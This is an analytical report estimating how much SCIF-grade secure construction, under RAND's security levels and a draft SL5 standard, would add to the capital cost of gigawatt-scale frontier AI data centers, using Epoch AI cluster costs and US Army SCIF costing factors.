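# Secure-Facility Costs as a Share of Frontier AI Cluster Spending

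## Secure facilities, AI clusters and how the cost share is defined

A frontier AI cluster is a set of linked AI chips, with the building, cooling and power supply that serve them, on which a company trains or runs its most capable models. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars. Some security specialists want developers to house frontier clusters much as the US government houses its most secret work, in sealed and alarmed rooms that let no stray radio signals out. This might add $400 million to the cost of a $40 billion site, or it might add $10 billion. An extra $400 million would hardly deter a developer that already had $40 billion to spend, but an extra $10 billion might.

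### Model weights and the five security levels

The rooms would mainly protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying for the data, research and computing that went into training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other things a thief would need. These are the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the model's architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights.

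RAND's researchers drew on interviews with 32 experts to set five security levels, each named for the attackers it should stop:

- Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professionals who look for easy openings and spend moderate effort on any one target.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, of the kind they can run more than 100 times a year.
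- SL5 should stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the levels below it. It says an SL3 or SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that someone "could plausibly" claim the same of an SL5 system. The experts also disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore an informed benchmark rather than a tested guarantee.

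RAND first addresses signal leakage at SL4, where it calls for protecting stored weights against eavesdropping and the simplest emanation attacks. At SL5, it calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. This SL5 entry links AI clusters to government secure rooms, which is why the cost of those rooms matters here.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presented a design for purpose-built SL5 sites and argued that companies can build them now with proven technology. These sites would only run already trained models, with fixed software and few outside connections, and RAND recommends them for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. SL3 is much closer to ordinary corporate practice. RAND's *Achieving AI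 Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks it into 262 controls that an organization could put in place within six to 12 months.

### SCIFs, ICD 705 and TEMPEST

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a room or building that a US intelligence agency has approved for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), intelligence material that a Top Secret clearance alone does not entitle someone to see. Most SCIFs look like offices. Isaac Fisher, a facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, writes in the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) that their unusual locks, heavy doors and lack of phones distinguish them. He counts more than ten thousand secure areas in the US private sector, including types with less demanding requirements than SCIFs. Companies clearly know how to build and run secure areas, but most of his examples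 are offices, conference rooms and laboratories, and a hall of AI chips drawing hundreds of megawatts poses different construction problems.

The governing rule is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2010. It allows agencies and their contractors to process, store, use or discuss SCI only in an accredited SCIF, meaning one formally approved as meeting the security standard.

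Two companion documents contain the construction rules. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) gives the principles. Walls, floor and ceiling must be solid, permanent and attached to one another, and must show visible damage if anyone breaks through. Alarms must detect intruders, and only authorized people may enter. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the details, including suggested wall designs and door criteria.

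These texts leave much to the accrediting official's discretion, so two SCIFs can both meet ICD 705 and still differ widely in cost. The official can approve a non-standard method that achieves the same protection. Inside the United States, ODNI also permits lighter construction and slower alarm response where outer layers of security make it more likely that someone will notice an intruder before they reach the SCIF. A fenced and guarded data center campus might well qualify.

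TEMPEST is the government's name for emanation protection, the measures that stop equipment from revealing data through radio, power-line or other unintended signals. The best-known measure is RF shielding, conductive material around a room or rack that weakens radio-frequency signals passing through it. Under ODNI's 2010 standard, a certified TEMPEST specialist reviewed the plans for a SCIF and decided whether the site required shielding. ODNI advised builders to install it during construction because adding it later costs significantly more.

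That has apparently changed. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a 2025 revision of ICD 705 as the largest in 15 years. It says SCIFs now need RF shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors, as well as measures such as power-line filters and shielded cables, and that many existing SCIFs will need a complete rebuild. Fisher puts the compliance deadline at the end of 2028, while the client alert says contractors have four to five years, depending on the agency. Both sources are secondhand accounts of the government's text, but if they are right in substance, prices from SCIFs built before 2025 will tend to understate the cost of a new one.

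A SCIF that complies with ICD 705 may still not meet NSA 94-106, the National Security Agency's specification for shielded enclosures, so a cost estimate has to treat secure construction and high-grade shielding as separate items. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* reports growing confusion in the industry over how the various requirements relate to one another.

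### The draft SL5 standard

RAND's levels describe what security should achieve, but a construction firm needs a specification. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt at one in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes as a project inside a non-profit organization. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse the contents. The Task Force cannot require anyone to follow the standard.

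The Task Force has in mind an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The draft concentrates on measures with long lead times, including buildings, because a company cannot retrofit them on short notice. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to.

The basic unit of construction is the Red Zone, a hardened area where a company may process or store protected information. Every machine on the protected network has to sit inside one, and so does every place from which staff reach that network, including remote offices. The physical requirements are these:

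- **Enclosure.** Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with enough sound insulation to defeat eavesdropping. There are no windows unless a safety code demands them, and then they must stay shut and carry shielding. Pipes, ducts and cables may not open a gap where they pass through.
- **Intrusion detection.** Sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors cover the interior. Someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if staff lock it in approved containers when they leave.
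- **Access vestibules.** Every entrance is a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, with multi-factor authentication and sensors that catch a second person slipping in behind the first.
- **Emanation countermeasures.** RF shielding keeps signals in, and dedicated power conditioning stops an outsider from reading activity off the power line. All equipment runs on cables, with no wireless devices at all.

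Some of these rules are easier for a data center to meet than others. A computing hall doesn't need windows, and large commercial sites often have mantraps already. Power and cooling are harder, because an AI cluster needs enormous amounts of both and each line has to cross the barrier. The alarm rule is also a poor fit for machines that run day and night. A working cluster can't be locked in a safe, so the five-minute limit seems to be the relevant one.

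The draft groups the systems that handle the weights directly in a more isolated Weight Enclave, for which Thiergart and colleagues add shielded racks built to NSA 94-106. Data cables running from the enclave out of the Red Zone must go through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when the traffic is encrypted.

An SL5 building cannot yet be priced precisely because its requirements are not fully defined. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need the full NSA specification or a reduced one, or whether isolating the weights takes a separate rack, room or building. They also let the choice of ICD 705 requirements depend on the threat, because a company worried only about stolen weights and encryption keys may need a different set from one that also fears sabotage. They cite the 2020 edition of the technical specifications, which predates the reported tightening,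 and suggest that SL5 may call for an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centers.

### Whether any rule requires it

ICD 705 applies to US intelligence agencies and the facilities they accredit. A developer training a commercial model handles no SCI, so the directive does not cover it. The developer also could not build to the standard and then apply for approval, because ODNI requires planning for any SCIF to begin with sponsorship by an accrediting official. Thiergart and colleagues instead let a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the facility. They list as an open question whether such a certificate gives meaningful assurance.

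The closest thing to a federal standard for AI data centers is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-239. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers and makes basic recommendations for securing the computing environment. NIST published the draft in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. Private organizations may use it voluntarily. The draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative, so a company could follow every recommendation without strengthening its building.

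NIST's guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts, and it expects that this one may too. ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, has published its own security requirements for AI computing platforms. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), they cover access control, secure start-up of machines, and separation between users who share a chip. Like NIST's guidance, they apply to the platform and not to the building.

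The current US administration has shown little interest in mandates. According to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, an executive order of June 2, 2026 bars reading its provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing or permits for AI models. The order concerns models and doesn't address what an agency might require of a building, particularly through a contract for classified work. But none of these texts requires an ordinary commercial AI site to be built like a SCIF. For now, a developer that built one this way would be choosing to take on a cost that its competitors could avoid.

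### The increment and the share

To measure that cost, one first has to strip out what the developer would have built anyway. Every data center has walls, doors and some kind of alarm. The secure-facility increment counts only the extra:

*Secure-facility increment = capital cost of the secure facility − capital cost of an ordinary data center of the same capacity*

Capital cost means money spent once on lasting assets. Capacity means IT load, the electrical power that the computing equipment draws, so the comparison is between a 100-megawatt secure site and a 100-megawatt ordinary one. The increment includes shielded racks. Thiergart and colleagues also want AI chips with tamper protection and encrypted links between them, but the increment excludes any premium for these features because it is part of the price of the chips.

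The security share sets the increment against everything spent on the cluster:

*Security share = secure-facility increment ÷ (capital spending on the ordinary cluster + secure-facility increment)*

The total includes the added cost of security, so security's share of the total is always lower than the percentage by which it raises the price. The gap hardly matters when the added cost is small, but it widens as that cost grows. For example, security that doubled the price of a cluster, a 100 percent increase, would have a share of 50 percent.

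The choice of denominator matters far more. In a made-up example, an ordinary building with its cooling and power supply costs $8 billion, the chips inside cost $30 billion, and secure construction adds $2 billion. The company spends $100 billion on all its capital projects that year, including this cluster.

| What the $2 billion is compared with | Total, increment included | Result |
|---|---|---|
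| The building, with cooling and power | $10 billion | 20% |
| The building and its chips | $40 billion | 5% |
| The company's capital spending for the year | $100 billion | 2% |

All three percentages are correct, so someone who wants security to look expensive or cheap can choose accordingly. This report uses the middle row as the security share. It matches the decision a developer faces, because anyone who puts up an $8 billion building of this kind intends to fill it with chips. The company-wide figure depends on what else the company is building. If its other projects doubled from $60 billion to $120 billion, the figure would fall from 2 percent to 1.25 percent, even though nothing at this site had changed. That figure also doesn't work for a developer that rents its computing, because the landlord makes the investment and recovers it through the rent.

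A weakness of the middle row is that the share can fall just because chips become more expensive. If higher chip prices raised the total from $40 billion to $80 billion and security spending stayed at $2 billion, the share would drop from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. Readers therefore need to see the dollar amount as well as the share.

The share excludes guards, background checks and lost productivity. These are running costs that recur every year, and they could be high at SL5. Under the draft standard, only people with the highest internal clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a vendor repairing a machine, needs a constant escort. Programmers may not work interactively inside a Weight Enclave, because all code must be tested and signed before it goes in. When RAND's experts debated the measures for SL4 and SL5, the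 most controversial were those they expected to seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. A developer could face that harm every year even in a building whose security share was 5 percent.

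## What a frontier AI cluster costs and where the money goes

An ordinary frontier cluster costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT load, or $38 million per megawatt, according to *Methodology*, in which the research organization Epoch AI explains how it tracks and prices large AI sites. Of the $38 billion, the servers and the network between them cost $26 billion. The other $12 billion pays for the building, its cooling and electrical plant, the land and the grid connection.

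One gigawatt is a realistic size for a frontier site. The largest site Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 MW of IT load. The second largest, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW, and Amazon uses it to provide computing for the AI developer Anthropic.

### Capital cost by item

Epoch AI also publishes a cost model of a typical one-gigawatt site in the United States. The owner is a hyperscaler, one of the few companies, such as Amazon and Google, that run computing on the largest scale. Every server is an Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips wired to work as one machine. The site is imaginary, and Epoch AI builds up its capital cost from six items:

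- Servers: the power draw of one rack determines how many racks a gigawatt can feed, and the research firm SemiAnalysis supplies the price.
- Networking: Epoch AI counts all spending on cluster hardware other than servers as networking.
- Facility: the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend publishes an index of data center building costs. Epoch AI averages it across the main US markets and adds 7 to 10 percent for liquid cooling.
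- Substations: the site's power needs determine the number, and a grid operator's cost guide supplies the prices.
- Fiber: the cost depends mostly on how far the cables must run to reach other data centers.
- Land: Epoch AI compares acreage with power at 18 large sites, then applies an average price per acre.

The table below divides Epoch AI's two totals, $26 million and $12 million per megawatt, using other published prices, so the individual rows are approximate. The split between servers and networking is based on *GPU Cost per kW_IT*, an unsigned web page that prices a GB200 rack at about $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with networking and storage. The shares for the shell and the power equipment come from a 2026 cost guide by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, as reported in CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*.

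| Item | Capital cost per MW of IT load | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $20.7 million | 54% |
| Networking and storage | $5.3 million | 14% |
| Building shell and site works | $2.0 million | 5% |
| Power infrastructure | $2.5 million | 7% |
| Land | $0.1 million | under 1% |
| Cooling, fit-out, contingency, fiber and the rest | $7.4 million | 19% |
| Total | $38.0 million | 100% |

The land estimate is the most uncertain relative to its size, but it hardly affects the total. Quartz (2026) reports an average price for data center land of $244,000 per acre in 2024. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* gives the area of the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, as 1,200 acres for a planned 2 GW, or 0.6 acres per megawatt. At the average price, land costs about $150,000 per megawatt. Cushman & Wakefield's guide gives a much higher share for land, 7 percent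 of a new build, probably because it includes expensive urban markets. Even at $3 million an acre, the top of Quartz's range for Northern Virginia, land would cost $1.8 million per megawatt, or about 5 percent of the cluster's cost.

The cost of substations and fiber falls within the rows for power infrastructure and the rest. Developers have to buy substations in large steps, so their cost does not rise smoothly with the size of the site. But *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes such items as typically small relative to total spending. According to the paper, most of a data center's cost scales with its IT capacity, which is why a price per megawatt can be used to estimate it.

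### What counts as a gigawatt

Prices per gigawatt are easy to misread because "gigawatt" can refer to three quantities. Server power is what the AI servers draw. IT load adds network switches and other computing equipment, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 times server power. Total facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and at peak it is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times the IT load.

A gigawatt of total facility power costs only about $30 billion, because part of that power runs the cooling instead of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a higher figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Nearly all of the difference between that and the later figure of $38 billion comes from the change of unit rather than a drop in price, since $44 billion divided by 1.14 is $38.6 billion.

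### How other estimates compare

Several sources put construction, without the chips, close to Epoch AI's $12 million per megawatt:

- CRA's *EFLOPS MWs The economics behind data center growth* (2025) gives about $12 million for a hyperscale site.
- Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*, a brokerage newsletter, gives $11.3 million for 2026, up from $7.7 million in 2020.
- ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts a 400 MW site in the United States at about $4 billion, or $10 million per megawatt.

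Cushman & Wakefield's range is much wider, from $8.9 million to $23.3 million, depending on the market. The firm also found that construction costs per megawatt had risen 21 percent since late 2024, so any single figure will soon be out of date.

Independent estimates of the total cost are harder to find. Phillips-Robins and his coauthors modeled the finances of a 100 MW site for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and found that IT equipment makes up around 70 percent of capital spending. But they took their capital costs from Epoch AI, so their figure is not independent of Epoch's. They also cite Bank of America, which puts IT equipment at about 80 percent and expects 84 percent for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. If $26 million of hardware were 80 percent of the total, only $6.5 million would remain for construction, which is less than construction costs in Cushman & Wakefield's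 cheapest market. Bank of America is probably assuming more expensive hardware.

The Investing.com article *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites an estimate by Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon that the factories making the GB200's chips receive 2.5 to 3 percent of a data center's capital spending, or $1.1 billion per gigawatt. As a rough check, this implies total capital spending of about $37 billion to $44 billion per gigawatt.

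The next generation will cost more. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the server manufacturer Foxconn expects a one-gigawatt site to hold up to 3,557 Vera Rubin racks at roughly $9.1 million each. The racks would cost about $32 billion, or 69 percent of the $47 billion total, much closer to Epoch AI's split than to Bank of America's.

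This uncertainty has little effect on the security share. If hardware stays at $26 million per megawatt and construction costs vary across Cushman & Wakefield's markets, the cluster costs between $35 million and $49 million per megawatt. An extra $2 million per megawatt for security would be 5.4 percent of the total at the low end and 3.9 percent at the high end. The same percentage error in the security cost would change the share just as much, and that cost is far less well known.

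### Why chips weigh more in the yearly cost

Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings do. To put both on the same footing, Epoch AI converts each purchase into a yearly cost, much as a bank turns a loan into equal annual payments. It multiplies the purchase price by a capital recovery factor:

*Capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

Here *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return that the company's lenders and shareholders require, and *n* is the asset's life in years. At a rate of 8 percent, the factor is 0.25 for something that lasts five years and 0.12 for something that lasts 15. Epoch AI's factors are 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for facilities. A dollar spent on chips therefore costs almost twice as much per year as a dollar spent on the building.

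Applied to the capital costs above, the factors give these approximate results:

| | Capital cost per MW | Factor | Yearly cost per MW | Share of capital cost | Share of yearly capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26 million | 0.24 | $6.2 million | 68% | 80% |
| Building, plant and land | $12 million | 0.13 | $1.6 million | 32% | 20% |

The table slightly simplifies Epoch AI's method, which treats land separately because it doesn't wear out.

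Including running costs, Epoch AI's total is $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion for the whole site. An earlier version, for a 100 MW site with older Nvidia servers, was $10.8 million per megawatt. Electricity accounts for most of the running costs, at about $0.6 million per megawatt a year. Epoch AI bases this on a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use at 71 percent of capacity, and 14 percent extra for cooling and other overheads. Rasgon's figure is more than twice as high, at $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt, because he uses a price of 15 cents. Even that is only about a fifth of the yearly hardware cost.

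The total depends heavily on how long the chips last. Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven.

This matters for security because secure walls should last as long as the rest of the building. Suppose that security adds $2 million per megawatt. It would make up 5 percent of the initial bill, but at a factor of 0.13 it would cost only $260,000 a year, or about 3 percent of the yearly capital cost. Security's share also falls if one simply counts purchases. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a 12-year life cycle and assume that owners replace chips every four years, so they would buy three sets. At today's prices, the three sets would cost $78 million per megawatt, and security would make up about 2 percent of everything bought over the 12 years. The share would fall less if the new chips needed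 new shielded racks, or if the developer had to rebuild part of the barrier to fit a different cooling system.

### Power plants on the site

Epoch AI assumes that the site draws all its power from the grid. Many developers don't want to wait for a grid connection, so they build their own gas-fired plants, at least to use until the connection is ready. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US project with its own power takes 18 months from approval to first operation, compared with 30 months for one that waits for the grid.

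Their model also implies a rough cost for the plant. Doubling the price of the turbines reduces the value of a 100 MW site by $168 million, so the turbines must cost about $168 million at the original price, or $1.7 million per megawatt. The actual purchase price may well be higher, because the $168 million is a loss in present value and allows for taxes.

A plant at that price would raise the cost of a one-gigawatt cluster from $38 billion to $39.7 billion. A $2 billion security bill would then fall from 5 percent of total spending to 4.8 percent. A permanent plant with spare turbines would cost more and lower the share further, but generation would have to cost $10 billion in all to bring the share down to 4 percent.

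The share drops partly because of how power plants are accounted for. A developer on the grid also pays for power plants, but through its electricity bill, which is a running cost. Two clusters with the same chips and buildings can therefore have slightly different security shares, depending on who owns the turbines. The grid-powered figure of $38 billion is the better base for comparing sites. It is still reasonable to count backup generators in the facility cost, because nearly every data center has them and builders treat them as part of the facility.

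### Costs and floor area at real sites

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a cluster close to this size. It has eight buildings, each with 103 MW of IT load, for a total of 824 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the cost at $31.2 billion, or $3.9 billion per building. Oracle, which owns the chips, announced in September 2026 that it had handed over six of the eight buildings.

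The Abilene figure is an estimate, not a disclosed price. Epoch AI applies the same cost per megawatt to every site, so the result of almost exactly $38 million per megawatt doesn't show that the rate is right. The figure probably leaves out the gas plant that supplies some of Abilene's power. If that plant could power the entire site, it would add about $1.4 billion, based on the Carnegie turbine estimate.

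Core Scientific is developing 394 MW of total power at a site in Denton, Texas, for up to $6.1 billion, or $15.5 million per megawatt, according to Lockwood's list of AI data centers, which draws on public sources. The price probably covers only the site and building, because it is too low to include a full set of current AI chips and Core Scientific is leasing at least part of the capacity to the cloud company CoreWeave. If total power is 1.3 times the IT load, construction costs about $20 million per megawatt of IT load, well above Epoch AI's $12 million but within Cushman & Wakefield's range.

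Floor area is important because builders usually price secure construction by the square foot. Amazon's New Carlisle site provides the most useful figures. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that it will have 30 buildings, 6.9 million square feet of floor space and 2.2 GW of power when complete. That is about 3,100 square feet per megawatt of total power. To convert this to IT load, one can use the ratio of 1.2 that Epoch AI normally applies to Amazon:

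*6.9 million square feet ÷ (2,200 MW ÷ 1.2) ≈ 3,800 square feet per MW of IT load*

A one-gigawatt cluster would then need about 3.8 million square feet, or 3,800 per megawatt. The per-megawatt figure would be 3,100 if Amazon's 2.2 GW already referred to IT load, and 4,400 if the ratio were 1.4. The estimate also comes from a single site, and a developer that packed its racks more tightly than Amazon could use a smaller building, with less wall and roof to secure.

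The cost of any security measure bought for each rack also depends on the number of racks. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kW. With other IT equipment included at Epoch AI's ratio of 1.14, a megawatt supports about 7.3 racks. The number for Abilene is similar, since Epoch AI thinks the first building there holds about 50,000 chips, which would fill 694 racks, or 6.7 per megawatt. A reasonable figure is therefore seven racks per megawatt, or 7,000 per gigawatt. At $3.9 million each with networking and storage, seven racks cost about $27 million, close to Epoch AI's figure of $26 million.

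The megawatt is a steadier unit than the chip or the rack. Foxconn's figures imply about 3.6 Vera Rubin racks per megawatt, compared with seven for the GB200, so the next generation could halve the number of racks to protect. Costs per chip also change quickly. IFP, a US think tank, put the capital cost of a data center with Nvidia's earlier H100 chips at about $45,000 per chip. On that GB200 figure, the equivalent is now about $75,000. But each new chip also draws more power, and Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time.

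### The shell and the equipment inside it

Secure construction mostly changes the building's shell, meaning its walls, floors, roof and doors. By Cushman & Wakefield's percentages, the shell and site works make up only 17 percent of construction cost, or about $2 million of the $12 million per megawatt. Cooling and power cost more at AI sites than at ordinary data centers, so the share at AI sites may be lower.

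Most of the remaining $10 million goes on things that a secure building would need in much the same form. Shielding the hall doesn't require a different transformer or chiller, but it adds cost wherever their pipes and cables cross the barrier. An AI cluster has so many of these crossings that the extra cost could be larger than the price of the shell alone would suggest.

As a rough guide, if secure construction doubled the cost of the shell from $2 million to $4 million per megawatt and changed nothing else, the security share would be 5 percent. If it tripled the cost of the shell, the share would be almost 10 percent.

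At 3,800 square feet per megawatt, the shell and site works cost a little over $500 per square foot, and the whole cluster, including chips, costs about $10,000 per square foot. Each extra $100 per square foot of construction therefore adds about 1 percent to the cost of the cluster if it applies to the entire floor. With seven racks per megawatt, the building has more than 500 square feet per rack, but a rack occupies less than ten. The rest is aisles, electrical rooms, cooling equipment, corridors and offices, and a developer might be able to avoid the extra cost for some of this space by leaving it outside the secure area.

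## What secure construction adds to the cost of a building

Building a large facility to secure standards in the United States might add about $320 to $650 per square foot. Monitoring the builders might add another $140 to $600 per square foot. These estimates come from applying a 2012 US Army costing method to a recent military price for office buildings. The Army designed the method for secure offices, so it could be quite inaccurate for a hall full of AI chips, but it separates the added cost into its parts.

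### What data centers already spend on security

A developer that ignored the secure standard would still pay for cameras, alarms and door controls. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025) puts physical security at 5 percent or less of a data center's build budget, and sometimes below 1 percent for major companies building at scale. Amy Dunton, managing partner of Sulton Security, wrote the paper for the Security Industry Association, the trade body for companies that sell and install this equipment. She argues that data centers spend too little on physical security, and she offers no survey or sample of projects to support the 5 percent figure. Her chart of a typical budget uses an older rule of thumb, 1 to 1.5 percent, which she thinks is now too low for many projects.

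Her build budget includes land, the shell, power and cooling, but not chips. Five percent of Epoch AI's figure of $12 million per megawatt is $600,000 per megawatt. At the 3,800 square feet per megawatt estimated for Amazon's New Carlisle site, that is about $160 per square foot, and one percent would be about $30.

This money is part of the ordinary cluster's cost, so it doesn't count toward the secure-facility increment. A developer that already planned to install mantraps and cameras would pay only for better ones. The saving is hard to estimate precisely, partly because budgets divide the work differently. Dunton notes that construction teams usually handle fences, gates and bollards, while security teams handle access control, video and alarms. The 5 percent may therefore leave out some perimeter costs.

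### What the extra money buys

Most of the increment pays for things that an ordinary security budget doesn't cover at all:

- Continuous walls, floor and ceiling: an office partition often stops at the hung ceiling, with cables and ducts running freely above it. SCIF builders have to carry the wall up to the structure and seal every joint.
- Acoustic protection: engineers rate a wall by its sound transmission class, a measure of how well it holds sound in. A better rating takes more layers, more insulation and heavier doors.
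- Treated penetrations: openings for pipes, ducts and cables need sealing and, where radio signals are a concern, perhaps a waveguide, a metal tube or duct that weakens waves passing through it.
- Alarms and controlled entrances: these are the sensors, special doors, locks and mantraps described earlier.

- Supervision of construction: someone has to make sure that nobody hides a listening device in the walls or in the materials.

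The last item involves a good deal of paperwork as well as guarding. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* (Lynch and Heup, 2024) describes the process for the Navy's construction command. A site security manager writes a construction security plan, which sets the rules for workers, site access and inspections, and the accrediting official approves it. During construction, the manager inspects the work and keeps a checklist of what the builders have installed. The official uses that record to decide whether the facility can open.

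### The Army's costing model

The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) turned these requirements into a simple costing method in Bulletin 2012-29, USACE's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012). The bulletin expired in October 2014, so its dollar figures are out of date. The method is still useful because its result is the extra cost of a SCIF and not the cost of the whole room:

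*Added cost per square foot = sum of the factors × cost per square foot of an ordinary office building*

An estimator does this calculation twice, once for the added construction cost and once for the cost of security administration, which is mostly watching the site and its workers during construction. Both calculations use the cost of a general-purpose office building of the same size and in the same location as the SCIF, at the prices expected midway through construction.

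The factors come from five choices:

| Choice | Option | Construction factor | Security administration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Up to 5,000 sq ft | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| | 5,000 to 50,000 sq ft | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| | 50,000 sq ft or more | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Threat | Low or medium | 0 | 0.50 |
| | High, but in a building with low vulnerability | 0 | 0.70 |
| | Critical or high, or in a highly vulnerable building | 0 | 0.90 |
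| TEMPEST | No shielding | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| | Shielding | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Location | United States | 0 | 0 |
| | Friendly country | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| | Other country | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Labor | United States | 0.10 | 0 |
| | Abroad, with US security staff nearby | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| | Abroad, with no US security staff nearby | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A SCIF without shielding still has a construction factor of 0.30 because USACE assumes every SCIF needs acoustic protection. Shielding raises the factor by 0.70, to 1.00, which is a larger increase than any other choice in the table adds.

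In the bulletin's US example, the Army is building a brigade headquarters of 43,400 square feet, and 7,500 square feet of it will be a SCIF. The threat is low or medium and the SCIF needs no shielding. An ordinary office of that size costs $252.40 per square foot. The factors, in the order of the table, are:

*Construction: 0.40 + 0 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.80*

*Security administration: 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.10 + 0 + 0 = 0.90*

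Multiplying by $252.40 gives about $202 per square foot for construction and $227 for security administration. Over 7,500 square feet, these come to roughly $1.5 million and $1.7 million, respectively. The headquarters costs just under $7 million without them, so securing about a sixth of its floor area adds 46 percent to the cost.

The same SCIF would cost much more to supervise abroad. In a friendly country with US security staff nearby, the construction factor rises to 1.00 and the security administration factor to 2.10. Added construction then costs $252 per square foot and security administration $530. A developer building a secure cluster overseas couldn't rely on US estimates, even if local construction were cheap.

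USACE intended the method for early budget requests and told estimators to replace the result with a detailed estimate once the project had a construction security plan.

### A large facility at current prices

The bulletin's largest size class starts at 50,000 square feet. New Carlisle's 30 buildings will average about 230,000 square feet, so a frontier cluster belongs in this class. In the United States, the construction factor is 0.70 without shielding and 1.40 with it. The security administration factor depends on the threat and ranges from 0.80 to 1.20 without shielding and from 0.90 to 1.30 with it.

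Converting these factors into current dollars requires a current price for an ordinary office. The Department of Defense's *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026) uses $503 per square foot in a worked example for an administration building with a reference size of 45,000 square feet, though the department warns that the example's numbers may not be current. Larger buildings cost less per square foot, so the department multiplies the price by 0.92 for buildings more than about three times the reference size. This gives $463 per square foot for a building as large as those at New Carlisle.

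| US facility of 50,000 sq ft or more | Added construction per sq ft | Security administration per sq ft | Total added per sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without shielding | $324 | $370 to $555 | $694 to $879 |
| With shielding | $648 | $416 to $602 | $1,064 to $1,249 |

These figures assume that the costs of secure construction and ordinary office construction have risen at the same rate since 2012. If shielding materials or workers with security clearances have become relatively scarcer, the factors are now too low.

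The current military guides don't offer a direct replacement for the 2012 factors. The text of the *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) contains no multiplier for SCIFs. Its standard unit costs include conduits, racks and trays for an intrusion detection system, but not the system itself or its installation. They also exclude cybersecurity, the preliminary work for electronic security systems, and protection against terrorism beyond the minimum. Department of Defense estimating rules let planners itemize costs that the standard price leaves out, as long as they document and explain them. A planner today would therefore price a SCIF from the project's requirements.

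Under the same rules, the Department of Defense allows a design contingency of 5 percent for a routine project that repeats a standard design and 30 percent for a unique project with extremely complex or innovative technology. An SL5 data hall would probably qualify for the higher allowance, since the SL5 standard is still a draft. A 30 percent contingency would raise the added construction cost with shielding from $648 to about $840 per square foot.

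### Supervising the builders

Security administration costs more than the added construction at every threat level if the building has no shielding, and at least 64 percent as much if it does. An estimate that includes only construction, such as thicker walls and better doors, could therefore leave out half the added cost of security.

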